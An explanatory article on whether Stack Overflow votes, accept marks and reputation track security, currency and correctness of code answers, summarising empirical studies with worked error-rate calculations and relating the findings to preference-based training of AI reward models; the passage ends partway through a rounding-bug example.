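# When crowd approval and verifiable correctness disagree on technical answers

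## What do approval and correctness mean for a technical answer?

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. Readers vote answers up or down, and many developers have treated a high score as a sign that they can copy an answer into their own software. Researchers later checked large samples of these answers for security flaws, outdated advice and errors, without regard to the votes. The votes and the checks often disagree, which matters beyond programming sites because AI companies rank and train their models partly by asking people which of two outputs they prefer.

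Approval is any sign that people favour an answer, such as an upvote, acceptance by the asker, a preference between two answers, or a verdict that it looks right. Verifiable correctness is a property of an answer that a procedure can check without asking for opinions, such as passing tests or breaking no security rules. An answer's judge is whoever approves or rejects it, whether a voter, a paid rater, an expert or an AI model.

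### How a Stack Overflow page works

A Stack Exchange page shows one question with its answers below, usually from different people. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed about five million posts and 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities, up to September 2014. Questions received almost three answers on average, but 42% received only one and about 10% received none. Half of the first answers arrived within three hours.

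Readers can vote each answer up or down, and the score beside it is upvotes minus downvotes. A score of 5 may mean 5 upvotes and no downvotes, or 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes. The rules make it easier to vote up than down. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a user needed 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down. A user who downvotes an answer also loses a point, according to Stack Overflow's help page *What's reputation?*. That page covers Stack Internal, the version of the software that the company sells for private use inside firms.

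Reputation is a user's running total of points, earned mostly from other people's votes. Each upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. Users gain powers as their points increase, and at 20,000 a user counts as "trusted" and can edit or delete other people's posts. Joel Spolsky, a co-founder, recalled in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018) his surprise that a number after a name was enough to make people feel rewarded. The number also led bystanders to defer to users with high totals. Skeet (2009), in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, wrote that a vote has two audiences: the author, who gains or loses points, and the readers, who see only the tally.

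The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. On the technical sites in Burghardt and colleagues' data, askers did so 59% of the time. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* explains that the mark means the answer worked for the asker personally, and that it isn't a final statement that the question has a perfect answer. Many askers never return to the page, and those who do may not move the mark when a better answer arrives. Still, for years the site pinned the accepted answer to the top of the list. In 2021 staff announced on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum for discussing the Stack Exchange network, that Stack Overflow would stop doing this and sort answers by score alone unless the reader chose otherwise.

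Stack Overflow's *Why is voting important?* instructs users to vote up posts that show research effort and are "useful and clear". The same page lists finding accurate information among the benefits of voting, so the company plainly hopes that useful posts will also be accurate. But the instruction doesn't include running the code, and the site has no way to detect whether voters did.

Few people now ask new questions on Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) counts 969 in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, the busiest month. Counts for single months are approximate. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1,442 for July, but the figure had fallen to 1,175 when Cornelißen checked. The monthly count had already almost halved by the time ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and it fell far more steeply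 afterwards. Experienced contributors are leaving too. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 of them for 17 months and found that those with high reputation were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

Old answers are also used as training data. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes an October 2026 statement in which the company's head of community wrote that its "human-validated" content serves to train and improve AI models. On the public site, that validation consists largely of votes, acceptance marks, comments and edits. Most of it is approval in the sense defined above, and it continues to have effects long after it was given.

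### What a check can settle

A programmer can check an answer in several ways without relying on other people's opinions. The most common is testing, which means running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Passing the tests shows that the code works on those inputs, but not that it works on others. A static analyser reads code without running it and looks for patterns that its makers have listed as faulty, so a clean result means that none of those patterns appears. A programmer can also compare the answer with the official documentation, or try it on the current version of the language or library to see whether the advice still holds at that date. The most demanding method is formal proof, which shows mathematically that the code meets a written specification on every input the specification covers, but not that the specification describes what the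 asker wanted.

Each procedure therefore settles only one property, and an answer can have one property and lack another. For example, Fischer and colleagues print a sample of Java code that opens an encrypted connection to a server. Normally a program checks the server's certificate, which proves its identity, and refuses to connect if something is wrong with it. The sample instead accepts every certificate from every host. It will pass a test of whether the program connects, and an asker who wanted to get rid of an error message has every reason to accept the answer, because the message is gone. But anyone able to intercept the traffic can now pose as the server and read what the program sends.

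That answer is correct in the ordinary sense that it does what the question asked, but it is not secure. Fischer and colleagues judged security by written rules rather than by taste. Code was insecure if, for example, it accepted all certificates, used an RSA encryption key shorter than 2,048 bits, or wrote a fixed key into the program. Code that used a security library and broke none of the rules counted as secure. High votes were not a sign that an answer was secure by these rules. The labels don't show whether a snippet solves the asker's problem.

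Being current is a third property, and an answer can lose it without its text changing. The 2019 rules tolerated version 1.1 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The body that sets internet standards formally retired that version in 2021, so an answer recommending it went from acceptable to outdated.

Unlike correctness, usefulness depends on who is reading. A correct answer does not help someone who cannot install the library it requires, while an answer with errors may still help a skilled reader by naming the right function. Finding out whether an answer is useful requires asking its readers, and usefulness is what the site asks voters to judge. A popular but insecure answer therefore does not necessarily mean that voting has failed at its purpose. It is a failure when readers take the score as evidence of a property that voters were not assessing, such as security.

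### How to measure a judge's errors

Once a check has labelled a set of answers right or wrong, those labels form an answer key, and it becomes possible to score a judge against it. Keys contain mistakes of their own, but suppose for the moment that this one does not. Take an invented case with 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 wrong:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
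|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, here 48 out of 60, or 0.8. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, here 20 out of 40, or 0.5, which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. It equals one minus specificity, so it is also 0.5.

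Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, combines the two kinds of error in one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3

J also equals sensitivity minus the false approval rate, which is how much more likely the judge is to approve a correct answer than an incorrect one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose approval carries no information, such as one who approves everything. Simple agreement with the key doesn't reveal when approval carries no information. The judge in the table agrees with the key on 68 of the 100 answers (48 rightly approved, 20 rightly rejected), but a judge who approved all 100 without reading them would still agree on 60.

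Approval in the table stands at 68% and correctness at 60%. The two figures look close, and someone who saw only the first might suppose that it tracks the second. It does so weakly. The approval rate follows from the judge's error rates and the share of answers that are correct:

approval rate = false approval rate + J × share correct = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68

If only 30 in 100 answers were correct and the judge stayed the same, approval would be 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 59%. Correctness would have halved, while approval would have dropped by nine points. An approved answer would also be less likely to be correct. In the first batch, 48 of the 68 approved answers were correct, about 71%; in the second, 24 of 59 would be, about 41%. The chance that an approved answer is correct therefore depends on the share of correct answers in the batch as well as on the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

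### From votes to reward models

Developers of AI systems collect people's approval to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and give any output a score. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model stands in for the people because training involves more outputs than they could read.

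The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives about 0.73, and a gap of two gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Correctness enters the formula nowhere. If people pick a wrong answer over a right one 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer one point ahead. And when both answers are wrong, a rater who has to choose will still produce a winner.

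In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used separate data sets for approval and correctness. The first holds 16,038 preferences from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which Frick and colleagues labelled right or wrong by procedures such as running tests on code. From the second set they drew pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and measured how often a reward model favoured the correct one. This rate serves the same purpose as Youden's J, but for judges who compare answers instead of approving them one at a time. A judge who guessed would be expected to score 50%. Frick and colleagues assumed that human experts would always prefer the correct answer in such a pair, an assumption that can be tested for answers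 to programming questions.

### How far voters resemble the people who oversee AI

Preference-based oversight means using preferences to steer or grade an AI system. The people who do it have much in common with voters on Stack Overflow. Both often judge by reading, without an answer key, and both consider clarity and apparent effort as well as correctness. Their verdicts also shape what gets written next. Upvotes earn authors reputation, and Fischer and colleagues found users pasting the same code under several questions, a habit that the points system rewards. In RLHF the pressure is more direct, since training changes the model itself towards whatever scores well.

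The differences affect what we can infer about one group from the other. Site voters choose what to vote on. On the technical sites that Burghardt and colleagues studied, 78% of answers had received at least one vote, and an answer without votes may be bad or just unread. To calculate specificity from such data, we must first decide whether rejection means a negative score, a score of zero, or the lack of an acceptance mark. Paid raters have to return a verdict on each item they receive, so their rejections are much easier to count.

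Voters also see an answer's score, whether the asker accepted it, and its author's reputation. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose the same answer after the asker had accepted it than before, so upvotes are not independent opinions. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, hides the models' names until after the vote, and a rater working alone doesn't see earlier votes.

A Stack Overflow score also adds up votes from many years, and one cast in 2011 counts as much as one cast in 2026, even if the software has changed or somebody has since edited the answer. Raters of AI outputs generally judge a fixed text on a single occasion, which avoids the problem of stale votes but also misses what later users discover. A programmer who finds an old Stack Overflow answer can try it, see that it fails on a newer version, and leave a downvote or a warning for the next reader.

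## Do votes on Stack Overflow tell secure answers from insecure ones?

Fischer and colleagues made the most direct comparison of votes with security in the 2019 paper that supplied the written rules quoted above. They labelled 1,429 answers about Java security by hand, 785 as secure and 644 as insecure, and compared their scores. A closer look at those scores suggests that votes carried almost no information about security in either direction, even though the insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones an average of 5.

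### From 25,855 snippets to 1,429 answers

Very few of the site's 40 million posts concerned security, so the team kept only answers to questions with any of 93 tags, such as "android", "openssl" or "cryptography", and used a program called Baker to pick out code that seemed to call a security library. That left 25,855 snippets from 23,224 posts, which was too many to read, so they searched for duplicates. They found 2,657 groups of near-identical code and read all 8,690 snippets in them. Almost two thirds had nothing to do with security. Of the rest, 1,802 broke none of the rules and 1,319 broke at least one. An answer can contain several snippets, and the team counted it as insecure if any of them was insecure.

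The sample contains only code that was posted at least twice. The sampled answers also had more views than those the team left out, so the results apply best to the code that readers were most likely to see, and less well to one-off answers.

The rules, which the team took from earlier work, cover five kinds of code:

| Kind of code | Examples of what counted as insecure | Insecure posts | Mean score, secure | Mean score, insecure | p-value for scores |
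|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL/TLS (encrypted connections) | Accepting all certificates or all hosts | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Symmetric encryption (one key locks and unlocks) | A fixed key in the program, or an old cipher such as DES | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Asymmetric encryption (a public key locks, a private key unlocks) | RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hashing (short fingerprints of data) | MD5 or SHA-1 for signatures or login credentials | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
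| Random numbers | Java's ordinary generator, or a fixed starting value | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All posts | | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

SSL/TLS was by far the worst category, with 355 of its 505 posts insecure. In the other four categories combined, about a third of the posts were insecure.

Secure and insecure code can look almost the same. The team examined ten groups containing both, and in each one the secure and insecure code passed different values to the same library functions. In one group, a user with more than 27,000 reputation points had written both versions because one asker wanted an encryption mode called ECB and another wanted CFB. The user didn't mention that ECB turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of output, so patterns in a message survive encryption.

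### A certificate check that approves everyone

The largest group of insecure duplicates had 32 copies of the sample described earlier, which trusts every certificate. The sample solves an ordinary problem that a developer can have when connecting an app to a company's test server. A certificate normally carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that Java already trusts to vouch for servers. Test servers often use a self-signed certificate instead, which anyone can make for free. Java cannot trace a self-signed certificate to an authority, so it stops the connection and reports an error.

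In Java, a component called a TrustManager makes this decision. One of its methods receives the server's certificate and must raise an error if something is wrong with it. If the method raises no error, Java accepts the certificate. The code in the popular answers replaces the built-in TrustManager with one whose method is empty, so every certificate passes. It also replaces the check that the certificate belongs to the intended host with one that always passes.

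The flaw is hard to notice because the app still encrypts its traffic, even though it no longer checks who is at the other end. On a shared wireless network, an attacker with a home-made certificate can copy the password and pass everything on to the real server, so the app appears to work normally. A secure fix adds the test server's certificate to the ones the app trusts, so the app still rejects all others, but this takes more code and understanding than emptying the method that checks certificates.

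Askers accepted 13 of the 32 copies. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, and comments under six others mentioned the vulnerability. The other 25 carried no warning. In the largest secure group, 65 copies of a snippet for logging in to Facebook from an Android app, askers accepted only 18. The two groups answer different questions, so this isn't a fair comparison of secure and insecure code. But the difference fits the purpose of the accept mark, which is to record whether an answer solved the asker's problem. Emptying the method reliably removed the error, while most of the Facebook answers did not solve the problem.

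### What the average score hides

Most answers on Stack Overflow collect a handful of points and a few collect thousands, but an average doesn't show this. Among 644 insecure posts, six with 1,000 points each would be enough to raise the mean by nine points, the whole gap between insecure and secure posts, even if the other 638 scored exactly like the secure ones.

The team therefore also used a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. It ranks all the posts by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a difference in ranks at least as large as the actual one if score and security were unrelated. For the whole sample it was 0.97, so the ranks of secure and insecure posts hardly differed.

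A sample too small to reveal a difference is a poor explanation for the high p-value here. The team also measured the size of differences with Cliff's delta. For scores, delta is the share of all possible pairs of one secure and one insecure post in which the secure post scores higher, minus the share in which the insecure one does. For a yes-or-no verdict, delta equals Youden's J. In this sample, the test detected deltas of only 0.07, in the number of comments and in the answerer's reputation. With groups of this size, a p-value of 0.97 corresponds to a delta of roughly 0.001, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure post, the secure one would score higher about as often as the insecure one.

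Fischer and colleagues conclude that insecure answers received more votes on average, which is true of the means. Their advice that users cannot rely on votes to find secure answers has better support, because it holds for both the means and the ranks.

Exposure probably explains part of the gap in the means. Discussions with insecure answers averaged about 36,600 views, and those with secure answers about 18,700. Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had more time to collect votes. Some became insecure only when researchers broke the methods they recommended.

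Scores differ in rank only for random-number code, where the difference is large and favours the insecure posts (a delta of 0.58). This is weak evidence that programmers prefer insecure code, because the category contains only about 30 posts. With five categories tested, there is also nearly a one in five chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.04 by luck. The secure posts were also seen far less, with 1,031 views on average against 56,700 for the insecure ones.

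A more serious gap in the analysis is that it pools answers from many discussions, whereas a reader usually chooses between answers to the same question. If secure answers tended to outscore insecure ones on the same page, differences in traffic between pages could hide the pattern. The paper describes one page with both kinds of answer but does not test for the pattern across the sample. On that page, the asker accepted an answer in 2011 that encrypted text with DES, a cipher whose keys are short enough for a computer to try them all. Commenters objected, and somebody posted a secure alternative in 2013, after the insecure answer had been collecting votes for two years.

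### Acceptance and reputation

Acceptance is easier to analyse than a score because it is a yes-or-no verdict. If the accepted answers count as approved and all others as rejected, the figures are:

sensitivity = 297 / 785 = 0.378

false approval rate = 239 / 644 = 0.371

J = 0.378 − 0.371 = 0.007

The specificity is 0.629, meaning that askers withheld the mark from 62.9% of the insecure answers, but they also withheld it from 62% of the secure ones. Most answers go unaccepted whatever their quality, because each question can have only one accepted answer. Given the size of the sample, J could plausibly lie between about −0.04 and 0.06. The mark was practically useless as a guide to security, since 44.6% of the accepted answers were insecure, compared with 45.1% of all answers.

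Labelling errors would also pull J towards zero, but they cannot explain a figure this low. If one post in ten in each group were mislabelled, independently of acceptance, the measured J would be four fifths of the true J, so the true J would still be below 0.01.

Reputation did a little better. The team's introduction reports that 26 of 72 posts by "trusted" users are insecure (36%), but their results section reports 71 of 208 (34%), and they don't explain the discrepancy. On the larger count, trusted users wrote 137 of the 785 secure posts and 71 of the 644 insecure ones. Treating authorship by a trusted user as approval gives a J of about 0.06. The difference is probably real, but a programmer who copied only from trusted users would still have got insecure code about a third of the time.

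Users can earn reputation points on any subject, which may be why the points are such a poor guide to whether an answer is secure. One Android expert with 17,700 points posted nine insecure snippets. The team looked at the user's profile and found no sign of intent to mislead.

### From the site into Android apps

Insecure answers do harm when somebody uses them. In an earlier study, Felix Fischer and a different group searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for security code that also appears on Stack Overflow (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*).

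The 2017 team started from about 4,000 snippets in posts tagged "android". Pairs of reviewers labelled the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers and judged 420 of them (31%) insecure. That is lower than the 45% in the 2019 paper partly because the 2017 rules were more lenient. For example, the reviewers accepted outdated versions of TLS if they saw no easy way to exploit the code. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to label the snippets from questions, based on the words in each snippet.

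Finding copies was harder, because Google Play distributes apps in compiled form and developers change the code they borrow. The team converted snippets and apps into graphs that record which instructions depend on which data, so a snippet could match its copy even if a developer had renamed variables or inserted lines. They found that 196,403 apps, 15% of the total, contained at least one insecure snippet.

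Most of those apps, 180,388, contained the empty TrustManager. Empty methods leave no graph to compare, so the team recognised this code by the names of its methods. Any app with the same few empty lines would have matched, wherever its developer got them. Most of the matches were to code in questions, where people post what they have already tried. Among 183,268 apps with insecure TLS code, 182,659 matched a snippet from a question and only 22,040 matched one from an answer. The team acknowledge that they cannot prove the code came from Stack Overflow, although they think it very likely. Their figures are good evidence that the flaw is widespread in real software, but much weaker evidence of how many developers got it from an upvoted answer.

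In the same study, secure answers had an average score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4, so it doesn't show the gap found in the later Java sample. But among insecure answers, those with a security warning posted under them averaged 15.5, and those without one averaged 6.2.

The vote averages do not show that warnings attract votes. Popular answers have more readers, so it is more likely that one of them knows enough to object. Answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, against 10,001 for those without. Many of the votes may also have come before the warning. Nor can the vote averages all describe the same set of answers, because the overall mean of 4.4 is lower than the means of both groups. The two higher figures probably cover only snippets that the team had found in apps. Experiments are needed to test how warnings affect readers.

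In 2019 Fischer and colleagues objected that the earlier comparison of scores covered only snippets whose copies had reached apps, so it could not represent how the community treats insecure advice in general. The objection is fair. The insecure answers that developers copied most had slightly higher scores than those they copied least (7.2 against 6.4), so a sample of copied code may favour popular answers. A similar worry applies to the 2019 sample, which contains only code that people had duplicated on the site. The two teams selected their answers differently, but in neither sample do scores usefully separate secure code from insecure code.

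Besides voting on bad code, users can edit it. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) found the original posts for 2,370 of the snippets that the 2017 team had labelled. Of these snippets, 687 were insecure, and users repaired nine of them between March 2016 and September 2023.

### An experiment with developers

Searching finished apps shows which flaws they contain, but it cannot show whether using Stack Overflow made the code worse. Michelle Mazurek, Yasemin Acar and others tested this in an experiment, published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. They asked 54 Android developers, including students and professionals, to write security- and privacy-related code under time pressure. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only books, and a fourth whatever they liked.

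Participants who had only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those with the documentation or books. But those with the documentation produced significantly less code that worked than the Stack Overflow group. A developer with a deadline therefore has a good reason to prefer Stack Overflow, even if the resulting code is less secure.

The experiment tested sources of information rather than votes. Participants didn't see the same answers with and without scores, so we can't tell how much the scores affected their choices. The researchers also examined the 139 discussions that participants had visited and found secure snippets in just 17% of them. Voting can only reorder the answers on a page, so on most of these pages even perfect voting could not have led a reader to secure code.

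### C, C++ and Python

The Java results could be specific to cryptography, which few programmers know well. Studies of other languages define insecurity more broadly and check for it in different ways. They find little sign that approval is a better guide to security in those languages, though none of them tests this as directly.

*A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ran a static analyser on 646,716 snippets and found weaknesses in about 2% of the answers. The median score was 0 or 1 however many weaknesses an answer contained. The paper reports no significant correlation between weaknesses and score, but it gives a p-value of 0.01, which would usually count as significant. In a sample of thousands, a correlation with that p-value can still be too weak to help anyone choose an answer. The study also found 73.4% of the weaknesses in unaccepted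 answers. Most answers aren't accepted in any case (62% weren't in the Java sample), so this figure means little without the share of all C and C++ answers that weren't accepted.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that users with higher reputations introduced fewer weaknesses. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the analysis on 2022 data, they found that reputation had an extremely small effect.

Jallow and Bugiel also repeated five other studies. In one of them, Hong and colleagues had flagged C, C++ and Android answers as insecure if certain kinds of security-related change appeared in their editing history. They flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others. On newer data the figures were 7.72% and 6.61%, so accepted answers were now slightly more likely to be flagged. Neither gap deserves much weight, because when Jallow and Bugiel checked samples of the flagged answers by hand,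 only 11% were really insecure, whereas Hong and colleagues had measured 91%. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the drop to changes in the code on the site. Some of it may instead come from the software, because when they ran the released version on the original data, it flagged more than twice as many answers as the original paper reported.

In 2019, Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz searched 44,966 answers about Python for six insecure practices, such as letting a user's input run as code. How common these practices seem depends on whether one counts code blocks, answers or questions. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) gives 3,685 affected code blocks out of 529,054, or 0.7%. But 7.1% of answers had at least one such block, and 18.1% of questions had at least one such answer.

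Among the 7,444 accepted Python answers, 9.8% were insecure, which implies a rate of about 6.6% among the others and a J of about −0.07 for acceptance. Askers were slightly more likely to accept an insecure answer than a secure one. Accepted answers may simply be longer, which gives a search for risky patterns more text to match, so this doesn't necessarily mean that askers preferred insecure code. Reputation made no significant difference, either in the original study or when Jallow and Bugiel repeated it. In the newer data, the share of accepted answers with insecure code had fallen to 2.2%. The community may not have caused this fall, because the number of snippets in the data had also halved while the number of answers had grown.

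A check that is too broad doesn't help either. Campos and colleagues ran a style checker over 336,643 snippets from accepted JavaScript answers and reported that every snippet broke at least one rule. Most violations were for things like missing semicolons. With no clean answers to compare, the result can't show whether acceptance favours better code.

High scores do not rule out vulnerabilities in C++ answers. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) reviewed code from 1,325 answers that developers had cited in GitHub projects. The answers had an average score above 82, and 69 of them contained vulnerable code. The study doesn't compare the scores of vulnerable and sound answers, so it doesn't show whether votes help tell them apart.

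The review shows how difficult it is to judge whether code is secure. Three reviewers trained in secure C++ examined the code, and their agreement before discussion was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. One snippet they labelled vulnerable runs any command it receives, which is dangerous if the command comes from a stranger but harmless if the programmer wrote it. Settling such cases took a professor and 12 graduate students, and the whole review took 868 hours. Someone voting on an answer has only the page to go on and usually only a few minutes.

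## Do votes catch answers that are outdated or plainly wrong?

Votes reflect outdated advice and ordinary bugs only slightly, although a crowd should catch these more easily than insecure code. Insecure code often works well, so it is understandable that voters approve it, while outdated or buggy code eventually fails and someone sees an error message. Readers make most corrections in comments and edits, which don't change the score, and authors never update most of the answers that readers report as outdated.

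### Outdated from the first day

Stack Overflow had no label for outdated answers, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched the comments under answers for the words "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date". (A deprecated function is one that its makers advise against using and may later remove.) They skipped any page where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, because the page might simply be about old software. The search found 52,177 answers. The team checked 669 of them by hand and found that 167, about a quarter, were not outdated.

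They then read 669 answers that really were outdated. Changes in third-party libraries or frameworks caused 31.7% of the cases, and changes in the programming language itself caused 30.9%. Most of the rest involved dead links and old versions of tools. Almost two thirds of the answers still worked for readers with older software, but a single score cannot show that an answer works only for those readers.

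Readers flagged 58.4% of the 52,177 answers within 24 hours of posting. Little software changes in a day, so these answers were probably already outdated when they were posted. In one case, a commenter pointed out the problem within two minutes and the author fixed it.

The figure is uncertain because it includes the quarter of answers that the search flagged by mistake. If all the mistakes fell on the first day, the true share would be about 45%, and if none did, about 78%. The figure also covers only answers that somebody complained about. People read a new answer closely on its first day, but there may be nobody checking it when it becomes outdated three years later, so answers that became outdated after posting are probably more common on the site than in this sample.

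Many outdated answers receive no complaint. *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined from GitHub* (Reinhardt, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Jing Zhou and Robert Walker in which 86 of 200 accepted posts used deprecated functions. Other users had reported only three of the 86.

A complaint doesn't usually lead to a fix either. Users updated 20.5% of the 669 outdated answers and added a new answer to the page in 6.3% of cases, after about four months on average. The team found no case in which the asker moved the accept mark.

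The search method may make this look worse than it was. If an author fixed an answer by adding "this function is deprecated, use the new one", the answer would then contain one of the search words, and the search would have skipped the page. But the team also ran a check that didn't depend on complaints. Internet standards are published as numbered documents called RFCs, and a new RFC often replaces an old one. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs, half cited one that had since been replaced, and users had updated only 5.7% of those. Some of these answers may cite an old standard for good reason, but hardly enough to explain such a low rate.

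### Why an old score stays high

The study of obsolete answers didn't compare scores, but old votes count as much as new ones, so a score is a poor sign of whether an answer is outdated. When a library changes, an outdated answer's score falls only if people then downvote it.

Suppose an answer has 500 upvotes and 10 downvotes, for a score of 490. Its advice stops working, and somebody posts a correct replacement that gains five upvotes a month and no downvotes. The replacement needs 491 upvotes to overtake the old answer, which takes more than eight years even if the old answer gets no more upvotes.

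Downvotes on the old answer would speed this up, but each one takes a point from the voter. *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), a post on Stack Overflow's blog, gives this penalty as a reason why downvotes are probably less common on the site than on Reddit. Some people also think it's unfair to punish an author for a change in somebody else's software. A user on the forum of Codidact, another question-and-answer site, wrote that it never felt right to downvote answers that were good when written. The user preferred to display an answer's context prominently and let readers decide whether it applied to them.

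The 2009 post also discusses a different way of ranking, based on the share of votes that are positive. With p for that share and n for the number of votes, an answer's rank depends on

(p + z²/2n − z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence interval. The result is the low end of that interval, a cautious estimate of how large the positive share would be if many more people voted. The old answer in the example gets 0.964. The replacement would overtake it with 104 upvotes and no downvotes, after 21 months instead of eight years. But the formula still ignores the age of votes, and on a page where almost nobody downvotes, the old answer keeps its high share.

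Stack Overflow kept the plain score. Its main change was to unpin accepted answers in 2021, as part of what staff called the Outdated Answers project. According to the announcement on Meta Stack Exchange, users had been asking for this since 2013, and the project's research showed that the company was "good to proceed". That does not show that readers found better answers afterwards. Unpinning helps when an asker accepted a poor answer and never came back, provided that a better one has more votes, but it does nothing about an outdated answer that has the highest score.

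Giving recent votes more weight deals with the problem more directly. Staff later wrote on Meta Stack Exchange that they planned to add a "Trending" order that does this. If, for illustration, a vote lost half its weight every year and the old answer's votes were all five years old, its 490 points would shrink to about 15, and the replacement could pass it within four months. But the method depends on people still voting on the page and knowing what is current. If there are few recent votes, a handful of careless ones could reorder the answers.

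### Code that leaves out a step

An up-to-date answer can still fail if its code misuses a library. A library's API (application programming interface) has rules for how programmers should call its functions. For example, a program should close a file after writing to it, and check that a list has a tenth item before reading that item. Code that breaks such a rule may work in a demonstration but crash in a real program.

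In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Tianyi Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) measured how often this happens. They examined how 380,000 Java projects on the code-hosting site GitHub used 100 popular functions. Their program, ExampleCheck, identified 245 candidate patterns of use that many projects shared, and the researchers kept the 180 that the official documentation confirmed. They counted code as possible misuse if it lacked a necessary call or a necessary structure such as error handling, made calls in the wrong order, or didn't check a condition first.

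Of 217,818 posts that used these functions, 31% broke at least one pattern. The team read 400 of the flagged posts and confirmed a problem in 289, or 72%. Some of the false alarms came from answers that mentioned the missing step in the text beside the code. This suggests roughly 22% of all the posts contained misuse, plus any cases the program missed. In *Should you copypaste code from Stack Overflow?*, a summary of the study, Lung reports that 76% of the problems would probably cause a crash.

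An earlier draft of the study, *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, prints several of the flagged answers. One stores loan rates for 15- and 30-year terms and looks up the rate for whatever term it receives. If someone enters 20 years, the lookup returns null, which Java cannot convert to a number, so the program crashes. Another answer creates an empty sorted table and immediately tries to get its first key, which also crashes the program. The asker accepted that answer and six other users voted for it. They were probably not careless, because the two lines show which function to call, and any reader would expect to fill the table first. But a reader who pastes the call into a program where the table is sometimes empty will still have a bug.

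Course slides on the paper by Tianyi Zhang and colleagues give the comparison with approval. Among posts that the asker had accepted or other users had endorsed, 29% broke a pattern, against 34% of the rest. With so many posts, a gap of five points is very unlikely to be chance. For an overall rate of 31%, about 60% of the posts must have had some approval, which gives

sensitivity = 0.6 × 0.71 / 0.69 = 0.62

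false approval rate = 0.6 × 0.29 / 0.31 = 0.56

J = 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06

So approval carried some information about misuse, though very little, whereas the accept mark in the Java security sample carried almost none (J = 0.007). A reader who used only approved posts would have cut the chance of coming across a flagged one from 31% to 29%.

The team found that highly voted posts were not necessarily more reliable. Posts with misuse also had more views on average. Lung suggests that popular answers tend to be short step-by-step explanations, written to be easy to read. Error handling makes an example longer and harder to follow, so an answer that teaches well may be less safe to copy.

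### A rounding bug that lasted nine years

The byte-count snippet shows how an answer can receive more than a thousand upvotes and still contain an error. In 2010 Andreas Lundblad answered a question about turning a number of bytes into readable text in Java, so that 123,456,789 bytes becomes "123.5 MB". The only existing answer used a loop to try each unit in turn. Lundblad saw that calculating the unit with logarithms would be neater.

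The code works in three steps. It divides the logarithm of the byte count by the logarithm of 1,000 and drops the fraction, which leaves 1 for kilobytes, 2 for megabytes and so on. Next it divides the byte count by that unit. Finally it rounds the result to one decimal place and adds the unit's name. As Lundblad (2019), in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!*, explains, this goes wrong just below a change of unit:

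| Bytes | Unit chosen | Before rounding | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123,456,789 | MB | 123.457 | 123.5 MB | 123.5 MB |
| 999,949 | kB | 999.949 | 999.9 kB | 999.9 kB |
| 999,999 | kB | 999.999 | 1000.0 kB | 1.0 MB |
| 1,000,000 | MB | 1.000 | 1.0 MB | 1.0 MB |
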